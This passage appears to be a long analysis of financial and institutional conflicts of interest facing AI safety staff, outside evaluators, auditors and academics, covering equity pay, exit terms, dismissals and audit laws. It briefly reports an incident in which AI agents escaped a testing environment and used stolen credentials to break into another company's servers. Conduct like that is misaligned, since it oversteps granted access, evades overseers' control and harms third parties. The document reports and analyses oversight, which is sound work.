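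The fourth premise is true of the shares but not of every financial pressure, because a researcher paid in cash can still lose her salary by annoying her managers. She may also have no power to stop a release, since executives often make the final decision. At the IPO price, each of Anthropic's cofounders held around $20 billion, so a 5% fall in the share price would cost each of them $1 billion. Paying safety staff in cash could make their advice more reliable without changing the incentives of the people who receive it.

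### Carlsmith's reasons for accepting equity

A reader, Scholl, asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable accepting Anthropic equity. Scholl thought anyone evaluating Claude's character should first make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums by concluding that further training or deployment was unsafe, and should ideally sell their other AI stocks too. He acknowledged that this is difficult, and was more concerned about shares in one's own employer, because an employee has much more influence over that company's value.

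Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing equity would go far towards removing it. But he said the sum was too large for him to turn down casually. He might donate much of it, but he also wanted the freedom to fund his own projects and change careers, as well as security and money to help his family. He planned to accept the equity for now, discuss the question with colleagues and friends, and give up the shares if he changed his mind.

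Most of this candid answer explains why the money is attractive, which is also why it might distort his judgment. The plan to reconsider also has a weakness, because if Anthropic does well, giving up the shares will cost him more each year, and the job and the shares will have had time to influence him before he decides.

Carlsmith was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. Companies could stop giving employees equity altogether, or pay only safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay comparable. Without either policy, people might expect safety staff to refuse their equity and accept much lower pay than their colleagues. Carlsmith worried that this expectation would push researchers, especially those who care somewhat about safety and a lot about money, into work on making models more powerful. He thought many strong AI researchers might fit that description.

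His worry is a good argument against voluntary pay cuts, but Scholl proposes changing the form of pay, which need not reduce the amount. A listed company can sell the shares it would have granted and give the employee the proceeds. If it has 200 safety staff who would each have received $2 million in shares a year, it needs $400 million in cash, and selling those shares dilutes the other shareholders no more than granting them would have. An unlisted company that is short of money has a better reason not to pay in cash.

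Some recruits would still object. A researcher who expects the share price to double will see $2 million in cash as half of what a colleague in another team is getting. The company could offer more cash, or accept that it will lose some people who are very optimistic about its prospects. That may not be a great loss for a job that requires scepticism about the company's products, but some of those people will also be very good at testing models. The survey of NIH scientists doesn't show how many such people a developer would lose, because it didn't include anyone who had already quit.

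### Do friends matter more than shares?

The Anthropic employee who replied to Carlsmith's post blamed his biases more on his surroundings than on his shares, and he gave several reasons for thinking that equity hardly affected him. He had found it easy to pledge half of his shares to charity. He said he would put much more effort into reducing his taxes if money motivated him. He also thought that a choice such as living in Berkeley or San Francisco affected someone's views about AI at least ten times as much as equity did.

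The auditor experiments give his view some support, but a company can change how it pays an employee without asking her to move house. Another reader suggested that employees refuse equity and also make an explicit plan for dealing with the influence of the people around them.

The employee's tax argument is weaker because tax planning takes deliberate effort, while the concern about shares is that they affect how people read evidence without any. The bias blind spot is another reason to discount his impression that money doesn't influence him.

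His colleagues want to support many of the same causes as he does, and their combined donation pledges are vastly larger than his. He estimated that if he owned no shares, he would still have 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. If so, paying one researcher in cash instead of equity would remove her personal stake but leave most of her charitable one. Someone outside the company who cares about a cause that Anthropic's employees fund also has a charitable stake.

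A blunter reply was that someone whose judgment depends on money is the wrong person for the job. The answer in the same discussion was that people measure AI risk so poorly that it will rarely be obvious when a particular decision puts human survival at stake. Even honourable people tend to rationalise when the evidence is that ambiguous, so a company can't solve the problem by hiring only people who would never knowingly trade lives for money.

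### The good that donations do

Carlsmith guessed that many people who share his charitable aims should be glad that various Anthropic employees, including some who work on safety, had accepted equity. The shares have made them far richer than cash would have. Someone who received $1 million of stock when a share was worth $2.91, the average strike price of the staff's options, would have had $28.5 million at the IPO price of $83. If they donated half, charity would get over $14 million, compared with $500,000 if they had taken cash and donated half.

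This comparison uses hindsight, and the stock could have become worthless. It is also a weak guide to new grants. For shares bought at $83 to rise as much again, Anthropic would have to be worth more than $40 trillion. A new employee who takes cash can donate it immediately, and the company could match cash gifts as generously as it matches shares, because nothing requires the match to depend on employees keeping a stake in the share price.

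For shares that safety staff already own, the case for donating supports selling them at least as well as holding them. A safety researcher could sell when the lock-up allows and put the money into a charitable account that owns no AI stock. She would give up any later gains, but neither she nor the charity would lose money if she ruled against a release. A pledge that leaves the money in Anthropic shares for years lacks this advantage.

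### Warnings against one's own interest

People tend to believe a warning more readily when the speaker stands to lose something by giving it, so a shareholder who says her company's model is dangerous is more convincing than someone with nothing to lose. But safety staff also have to approve models, and an approval is less convincing when the speaker profits from it.

Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous. An evaluator paid in cash objects to 90% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, to 10% of the safe ones. An evaluator with shares is more reluctant and objects to 60% of the dangerous models and 2% of the safe ones. These figures are invented, but any similar reluctance would have the same kind of effect.

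| | Paid in cash | Paid in shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if she objects | 50% | 77% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if she approves it | 1.2% | 4.3% |
| Dangerous models approved per 1,000 tested | 10 | 40 |

The shareholder's objections are more reliable, but she approves four times as many dangerous models. The company could correct the other evaluator's false alarms by retesting those models, but nobody is likely to recheck a model that has passed.

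Outsiders often don't give shareholders extra credit for warning about AI, because many take the warnings for advertising. Miles Brundage, who led a team at OpenAI that advised on preparing for highly capable AI, resigned in October 2024 partly for this reason. Fortune (2024) reported that he hoped to warn people more effectively from a nonprofit, because people often dismissed such claims as hype "when they come from industry".

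Equity has not stopped employees from calling for a slowdown in general terms. In July 2026, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for one, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, says that 394 of the signatories worked there. Many of the signatories presumably held equity. But one signature among a thousand hardly affects a share price, and signing didn't require anyone to block a particular product. The open letter is therefore weak evidence about what the signatories would do if a release depended on them.

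### Five alternatives to ordinary equity

A developer could reduce its safety staff's financial stake in several ways. For each, the table shows how much a researcher who would otherwise receive $2 million in shares would lose if a safety ruling cut the share price by 5%.

| Arrangement | Loss from a 5% fall | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary shares | $100,000 | She profits from lenient rulings |
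| Cash of equal value | $0 | Leaves her existing shares untouched |
| Diversified fund, 2% of it in the employer | $2,000 | May hold other AI companies |
| Delayed cash, paid if no accident happens | $0 | Someone must decide what counts as an accident |
| Hedged shares | About $0, plus the cost of the hedge | Law and company rules often forbid it |
| Recusal of large holders | $100,000, but someone else makes the ruling | Excludes experienced staff |

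*Cash of equal value* is the simplest option and works best for people who have not joined yet. A researcher who already owns $44 million in shares and switches to cash next year still loses $2.2 million in the example above. The company would have to combine cash pay with a sale of her existing shares, and the lock-up delays that sale.

A diversified fund would let the researcher benefit from stock market growth while barely depending on her employer's success. The fund should exclude AI companies, or at least hold few of them, because a warning about a danger shared by all advanced models could lower all their share prices. The company could still release her units over four years, which would encourage her to stay without tying her pay to its success.

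*Delayed pay* would work like the bonuses of senior staff at British and European banks, which have had to postpone part of the money so that they can withhold it if a deal later goes wrong. This approach is hard to adapt to rare disasters. The researcher in the earlier example would gain $500,000 from a release with a 2% chance of a serious accident, so the company would have to withhold $25 million after an accident to cancel out her gain. If her shares led her to put the chance at 0.5%, it would have to withhold $100 million. No payment would help with an accident so severe that money no longer mattered.

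Paying staff for good safety outcomes also gives them a reason to hide bad ones. It would be better to tie the payment to the quality of their work. An outside team could retest a sample of models each year and reduce the payment if a researcher's report missed a danger she should have found. She would then lose money for careless work even if no accident followed.

*Hedging* means buying something that gains value when the shares fall, such as a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price. A researcher with enough put options would hardly care whether her ruling lowered the share price, but with too many, she would profit from raising false alarms. Buying them could also be illegal if she knew about alarming test results before the public did. Lock-up agreements and company policies commonly forbid staff to hedge anyway. A developer could avoid some of these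 problems by having a bank buy the options on a fixed schedule, but it would pay a lot to turn shares into something close to cash.

*Recusal* leaves everyone's pay alone and takes decisions away from people with large holdings. A limit as low as the $15,000 that NIH allowed its senior staff would disqualify most of Anthropic's employees. A limit of $10 million might still exclude about half of them, probably including many of the most experienced. The company could let large holders present evidence and answer questions while a small group on cash pay made the decision. The large holders might still influence that group informally, especially if one of them managed its members.

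No frontier developer appears to have announced any of these arrangements for its safety staff. Google DeepMind's employees can diversify by selling their vested Alphabet stock, but nothing requires them to. Anthropic's rule that its trustees hold no stake does not cover its safety staff.

When OpenAI's directors make safety and security decisions, they must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, describes this rule as the most important of 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained. The rule would forbid a director to approve a dangerous model because it was profitable. But a director with a financial stake could follow the rule sincerely and still read the evidence too favourably, which recusal would prevent.

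One reader of Scholl's post thought it would be easy to pay safety staff in cash, unless companies had the incentives that people denied they had. Two years later, no company seems to have such a policy, which is some evidence that developers don't consider the conflict of interest serious, or that they see it as useful. This isn't conclusive, since they may also worry about recruitment, or about resentment between teams that do similar work for different kinds of pay.

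### Leaving and dismissal

All of these arrangements address how the share price affects a researcher's wealth, but she may have more to lose if she resigns or the company fires her. Suppose she has $3 million in unvested equity. A 5% fall in the share price would cost her $150,000, while dismissal would normally cost her the full $3 million. If she thinks objecting to a release would raise her chance of dismissal by ten percentage points, the expected loss is $300,000, twice the loss from the fall in price. Cash that vests over several years would create the same pressure not to object.

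#### OpenAI's exit terms in 2024

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing all their equity, including what had already vested, if they didn't sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI forecasting and governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left that year. He was prepared to lose shares that he said made up most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI dropped them, so he did not have to give up his shares. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

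Some critics distinguished OpenAI's terms for departing employees from agreements that offer something extra in return for silence. An employee who turns down such an offer keeps everything she has earned, whereas OpenAI's terms threatened what employees believed they already owned. Both kinds of agreement can keep the public from learning about a danger, but terms like OpenAI's put more pressure on anyone whose savings are mostly company shares.

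Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what they could publish. Paying those researchers in cash would not have removed either problem.

#### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and Hubinger publicly supported his resignation. Coxon had been there for four months, and employees had to stay for six before any equity vested. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon said he "no longer [had] anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Researchers who had resigned from other companies over safety had presumably stayed, whether deliberately or not, until some of their stock vested.

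He has not said how much he gave up. If his grant had been worth $4 million over four years and an eighth of it vested after six months, two more months of work would have earned him $500,000, far more than any other two months there. He would also have given up the remaining $3.5 million, which would have taken another three and a half years to earn.

His sacrifice makes it hard to explain his warning as an attempt to get richer. But he kept equity in his previous employer, OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic, the company he was leaving. A warning that hurt only Anthropic could have helped OpenAI. His warning was about both companies, so it was more likely to lower the value of his remaining shares than to raise it.

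A costly resignation shows that the person is sincere, but not that they are right. Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared it would do so later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought staff sometimes used "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China to justify pushing ahead. His departure is therefore better evidence of what an insider expected than of anything the company had done.

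#### The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

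OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each of them had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo said the company strongly agreed with their safety recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

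The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him only verbally, and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. He considered the stated reason a pretext. Wang's dismissal concerned an executive's email account. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported her explanation that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

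All three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site, which had reported in September that the model might be harder to monitor. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, they wrote that the company had begun punishing conduct it had treated as normal a month earlier. They feared that their former colleagues no longer knew what was allowed, and that OpenAI might use the case to restrict outside auditors' access.

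An earlier dismissal at OpenAI led to a similar dispute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, said the company accused him of leaking information because he had shared a document with outside researchers for comment. He said it also told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written a memo criticising its security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

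OpenAI has not published the evidence against Korbak, Wang and Balesni, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The company may have had good reasons that it can't disclose without revealing the same sensitive information. Whatever its reasons, a researcher who sees three colleagues lose their jobs, and believes that one of them was fired for talking to an evaluator, has reason to talk to evaluators less. If she is wrong about why they were fired, she can learn that only from a clearer explanation.

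OpenAI could have asked an independent reviewer, bound to secrecy, to read the evidence and publish only whether it supported the dismissals. A developer could also promise safety staff written reasons for any dismissal and let their pay keep vesting until such a review ended. Someone who had mishandled secrets would keep a few more months of pay, which is little compared with the $3 million that an honest objector might otherwise fear losing.

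## Outside evaluators and researchers who depend on developers

An outside evaluator may own no shares in an AI developer and still depend on it for contracts, access to models and permission to publish. Independence means freedom from any party able to reward or punish the findings, and four questions help to establish how much of it an evaluator has:

- Who chooses the evaluator?
- Who pays?
- Who grants access to whatever the evaluator needs to see?
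- Who controls what the evaluator publishes?

A city restaurant inspector is independent of the restaurant in four ways. The city assigns the inspector, the city pays the salary, the law guarantees access to the kitchen, and the city publishes the grade. An inspector would have none of this independence, however honest she was, if the restaurant chose her, paid her, showed her only some rooms, and could edit her report. AI evaluators fall between these two cases, and each has given up a different part of its independence.

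### METR, Apollo Research and Transluce

METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI asked to examine its July incident, is the strictest of the three about money. Donations and a small contract with the European AI Office fund its work. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it declines gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a large amount of free model access from developers.

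The ban on employees' gifts does not extend to investors. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor has been Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor. The tie is weak, since Tallinn gives because he fears AI, but it shows how hard it is to find safety funding from donors who hold no shares in AI companies.

METR depends on developers mainly for access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which were partnerships with the developer. The other three examined DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, whose weights anyone could download. METR can therefore evaluate any public model it chooses, but the most capable models spend some time inside the company before release, and METR needs the developer's invitation to evaluate them during that period.

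Developers also review what METR writes. In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check for confidential information, not approve conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions or soften its tone after the review, but it told readers that OpenAI had a legal right to block material. Knowing that a company has this right can influence what an author writes, even if the company never uses it.

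METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a different procedure, used in a joint exercise with several developers. The companies shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote each company a private report, the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. This removes one source of pressure, because companies don't have to hold a launch until the result is ready.

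In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access". Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), argues that evaluators need independence and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic doesn't apply this rule to its own safety staff, who judge the same models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

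Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

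The point about authority is the strongest. Expelling METR after such a public promise would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection. But a company that wanted less scrutiny could narrow access gradually, which would be much harder for outsiders to notice. The social ties are also a conflict of interest, though a rule against them would be hard to apply in a field where most qualified people know one another.

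Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, takes nearly the opposite view of payment. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair compensation, as in older industries, and says it generally asks for the market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and it recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation.

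A market fee has some advantages over a gift because its size is fixed in advance and it ends when the work does. But in the auditor experiments, people favoured the side they worked for even when paid a flat fee, so Apollo's ban on contingent payment removes only the most direct incentive for bias. METR's refusal of payment doesn't guarantee impartiality either, because an unpaid evaluator can still come to see itself as working with the company.

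Apollo has since acquired another kind of stake. In January 2026 it left its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) announced that it had raised money from investors to build tools that monitor AI coding agents, and that it would first seek customers among companies at the frontier of building or using such agents. Some of the companies it evaluates could therefore buy its product. Suppose a developer pays Apollo $1 million for an evaluation and might later spend $5 million a year on monitoring. Rules about the evaluation fee would not cover the monitoring revenue, which depends on the developer's goodwill.

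To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. The seat's first holder is Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement even though he thought refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. He is a credible choice, but the other two directors can outvote him.

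Transluce, a nonprofit launched in 2024, accepts money that METR would refuse and publishes the amounts. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. It received nothing from the companies and, as of November 2026, had carried out no paid evaluations.

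Transluce bars people from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependant. Its reports on a particular model must disclose money from the model's developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or the employees of either. Including competitors is sensible, because an evaluator could please a donor at Anthropic by being harsh about OpenAI.

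However, the policy defines a "developer employee" as someone who worked for a developer at the time of the gift. If an engineer left Anthropic in March with $50 million in shares and donated $1 million in April, her gift would not count toward the published percentages, even though her remaining wealth would depend on the company.

### The OpenAI pilots

In November 2026 OpenAI announced its own programme. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, in 2025, so OpenAI's main rival partly owns one of the four assessors.

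OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports this, saying that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

| Question | Terms of Transluce's six-week pilot |
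| --- | --- |
| Who chooses? | OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member |
| Who pays? | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who grants access? | OpenAI, which decides on every request for more |
| Who controls publication? | Transluce writes the report; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

The last restriction matters most, because Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use. If Transluce found that this model deceived its overseers, the public would not learn of it from the report. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them.

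Transluce won the right to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months, obtained a similar right to explain the limits of its work. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency." These rights let readers see where an evaluator lacked independence, but they don't make it independent. They also give developers a reason to grant access, because a refusal can be made public.

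Evaluators working inside a company rely on its employees to tell them where to look. OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says he was fired for how he communicated with METR. His dismissal may limit what evaluators learn, whatever their contracts allow.

### FrontierMath

Undisclosed funding can damage trust in a result even if the result is correct. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, released FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch added a note to its paper disclosing OpenAI's support for the project only after that announcement.

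Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about Epoch's partnership with OpenAI. Epoch explained in January 2025 that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, except a set that Epoch held back, and had promised verbally not to train its models on them. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, acknowledged that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors.

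OpenAI had paid for the test, could see most of the answers, and had a say in when the public learned either fact. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model with more computing power, on a somewhat different set of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that the company cheated. But if Epoch had kept the answers to itself, nobody would have needed to rule out cheating, and prompt disclosure would at least have let readers discount the first score.

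Epoch AI now lists its paid work, including a small pilot for a new benchmark for Anthropic in 2024 and model evaluations for xAI in 2025.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when a company stops choosing and paying its own auditor comes from Gujarat, in western India. The state requires many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants.

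About half of the plants, selected at random, continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The researchers and the regulator randomly assigned auditors to the other plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot in the air), but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that had exceeded the limit. In response to the more accurate audits, plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

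Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully when the plant was not paying them. The old system was a case of institutional corruption, and better incentives reduced it without replacing the auditors.

The experiment changed several things at once, so its results can't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the central pool, the repeat measurements and the bonus. Many of the false readings were also probably deliberate, whereas AI evaluators face a subtler pressure, and nobody has accused METR or Apollo of inventing numbers.

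Applying the experiment's design to AI would require a body with the legal power to assign evaluators and collect a levy from developers. The evaluators would need a right of access, since developers could otherwise turn away those chosen by lot. Someone would also have to repeat a sample of the work. A second team could rerun a fixed set of tests, much as a technician can sample a chimney's emissions twice. For estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, which can't be remeasured, the team could still check whether the first team had overlooked evidence.

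Qualified people would be harder to find than money. Suppose each of five developers had its own team of six evaluators all year, and another team of six rechecked a sample of their work. At $500,000 each, these 36 people would cost $18 million a year, a small sum for five large developers to share. But METR, one of the best-known evaluators, lists only 25 technical staff. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the right skills for a strong regime, such as one proposed in Massachusetts, and that training more may take longer than many realise.

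Random assignment is also less effective when there are few evaluators. If six organisations qualify and three have to step aside because a developer's employees fund them, each of the remaining three can expect to examine that developer a third of the time on average, and both evaluator and developer would know they were likely to meet again. Paying evaluators from a central fund would still help, because the developer couldn't reward a lenient report with the next contract.

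### The Illinois audit rule

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. Under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, these companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and have an independent third party audit them every year. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

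The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that the Act bars a developer from retaining an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and that the developer may pay for the audit but may not make any payment depend on the result. The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

These terms would stop an auditor from owning Anthropic shares, and Anthropic from owning part of its auditor. But the developer still chooses and hires the auditor, and the fee is the one financial tie the law permits, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report would lower the chance of another contract from 90% to 60%. The report would cost the auditor $1.5 million in expected fees the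 next year, even though this year's payment didn't depend on the result.

The law is stronger on access. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, developers must give auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents they publish in redacted form. An auditor in Illinois will therefore have a legal right to material that METR and Transluce now have to negotiate for.

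The developer again controls publication. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the developer has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to post a "high-level summary" online. That summary could be accurate and still omit the auditor's most important finding.

| | Chooses the auditor | Pays | Grants access | Makes findings public |
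| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat, old system | Plant | Plant | Law | Report goes to regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random draw | Central pool | Law | Report goes to regulator |
| Illinois from 2028 | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | Law | Developer posts a summary |

Illinois lets developers choose and pay their own auditors, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Its auditors may do better than Gujarat's because they will have more reputation to lose and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. But accountants have long faced both constraints, and the experiment with professional auditors still found that they favoured whoever had supposedly hired them.

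It is also unclear whether the ban on financial interests covers gifts from a developer's employees or shares held by an auditor's individual staff. A gift from an Anthropic employee's own savings comes from neither the developer nor the auditor, so an organisation like Transluce might qualify despite relying on such gifts. A regulator could settle both questions by adopting rules like Transluce's, with a cap on donations from developers' employees and recusal for staff with shares. Wilson Sonsini describe the audit as checking whether a developer meets the law's requirements for its published framework, so an auditor could find that a company had fully followed a weak plan.

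### Academics

Many university researchers work with companies or for them. Bosten and Kleinberg found a company affiliation on more than a quarter of the language-processing papers they counted. The share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, then rose to a peak of 36% in 2022. The share was 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's most prestigious conferences, and 18% at workshops. Only about a tenth of the papers with a company affiliation came entirely from companies. The rest also had authors from outside industry, so the ties are mainly collaborations.

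Bosten and Kleinberg attribute much of this to resources. Modern research needs data and computing power that universities often can't afford but companies can supply. Academics who rely on free access to a developer's models have the same problem as METR, usually without a published policy like METR's. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, doesn't require authors to declare conflicts of interest. Bosten and Kleinberg propose that authors declare them in a short statement or a checkbox when they submit a paper. This would take almost no effort, though experience in medicine suggests it would do more to inform readers than to change authors' behavior.

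Disclosure matters more when researchers give political advice. In 2024 seventeen authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that policymakers should demand strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that five of the seventeen had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies, including World Labs, Together AI and Databricks. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming the authors or companies.

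Many specialists already knew about these positions, but the article was meant for readers such as legislators' assistants, who probably didn't. The advice also suited the undisclosed interests, since a high standard of evidence tends to delay regulation that could affect these companies.

That doesn't make the advice wrong or insincere. Twelve of the seventeen authors were not on the list, and Casper and colleagues quote others who reject policy based on speculative estimates of risk, including the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They also warn against treating everyone who calls for more evidence as one camp. Their main argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that companies control much of the evidence about AI risk, so governments should first make them reveal more of it.

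Casper and colleagues also revive a comparison that Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla made in 2020 between large technology companies' funding of AI research and the tobacco industry's funding of health research. The Abdallas found that most of the computer science faculty they examined had received money from these companies or worked for them. They asked readers to imagine a health policy conference whose speakers and organisers relied on tobacco money.

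The comparison with tobacco companies dates from when the main worries were bias, surveillance and the power of technology companies, and it fits less well now. Tobacco companies denied for decades that their product was dangerous, whereas Anthropic warns investors that AI could threaten humanity's existence. A developer that accepts the general danger can still prefer research that finds its own model safe, or that studies risks it already knows how to fix. The tobacco precedent is more useful for understanding how developers might choose research topics than for understanding outright denial.

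### Grants from AI shareholders

Safety charities may soon receive far more from AI shareholders than developers have ever paid for evaluations. Anthropic's staff have pledged shares worth tens of billions of dollars, and the company's match would more than double the total. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimated the coming funding at $40 billion a year and said it depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic's listing, presumably one of the two, has since taken place.

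Critics fear that charities hoping for grants from Anthropic employees will soften what they say about the company. This could happen without any donor making a threat. Suppose a charity with a budget of $5 million thinks it has a 20% chance of a $10 million grant from these employees, and expects a harsh report on Anthropic to halve that chance. The report would cost it $1 million in expected income, a fifth of its budget. Its director might never do this calculation, but she would know that a harsh report was more awkward to publish than a mild one. The charity could also avoid having to soften a report by studying a different company.

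The money also passes through a small group of people. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that have called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. It found the same names recurring on their boards. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. It also traced much of the organisations' growth to donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

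Bak-Coleman dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", so he has reason to distrust organisations that take them seriously. The overlaps are real, but they don't show the direction of any bias. Fear of AI may lead donors to reward alarming findings, while owning AI shares may lead them to prefer reassuring ones, and donors at Anthropic often have both motives.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Someone looking for bias could therefore suspect Redwood of being too hard on OpenAI, although OpenAI had itself acknowledged the break-in.

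Several factors reduce the pressure on charities to soften their criticism. The donors at Anthropic are thousands of individuals who disagree with one another, and some would rather fund a harsh critic than a polite one. Evan Hubinger, who publicly agreed that AI companies are gambling with people's lives, is unlikely to punish a charity for saying the same. A charity that looks bought also loses the trust that makes it worth funding. Once donors have sold their shares, bad news about Anthropic no longer reduces the size of their next grant.

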